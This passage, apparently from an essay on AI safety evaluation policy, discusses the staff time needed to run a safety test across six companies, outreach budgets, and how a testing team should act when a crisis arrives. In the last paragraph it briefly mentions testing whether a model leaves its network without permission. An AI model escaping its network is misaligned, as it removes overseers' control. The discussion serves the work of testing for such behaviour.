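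Staff time is the easiest thing to forget. If the test takes two people three days for each model, testing one model from each of six companies takes 36 days of staff time. Four people would need nine working days if they did nothing else, but they would also be answering calls from journalists and officials. The team could train another organisation to run the test, or turn it into software that companies can add to tests they already do. American cities were much more likely to keep using an improved letter when somebody already had the job of sending one, and the same may be true of AI safety tests.

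None of this needs a large budget. A team that spends 15 days a year on drafts, half a day a week on contacts and 10 days a year on two rehearsals would use about 50 days, a little under a quarter of one person's working year. That might be enough to raise the chance that a decision-maker knows about the test from 10% to 50%, as in the earlier calculation, though nobody has measured how much such work achieves.

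The next crisis may still have nothing to do with the team's test. If criminals use a freely available model to shut down a bank, the model will have done what its users asked, so testing whether it leaves its network without permission wouldn't have prevented the attack. The team will have the contacts, the messenger and the official's attention, and will be tempted to recommend its test anyway. It would do better to pass on someone else's proposal that fits the crisis, so it should read a few such proposals in advance.
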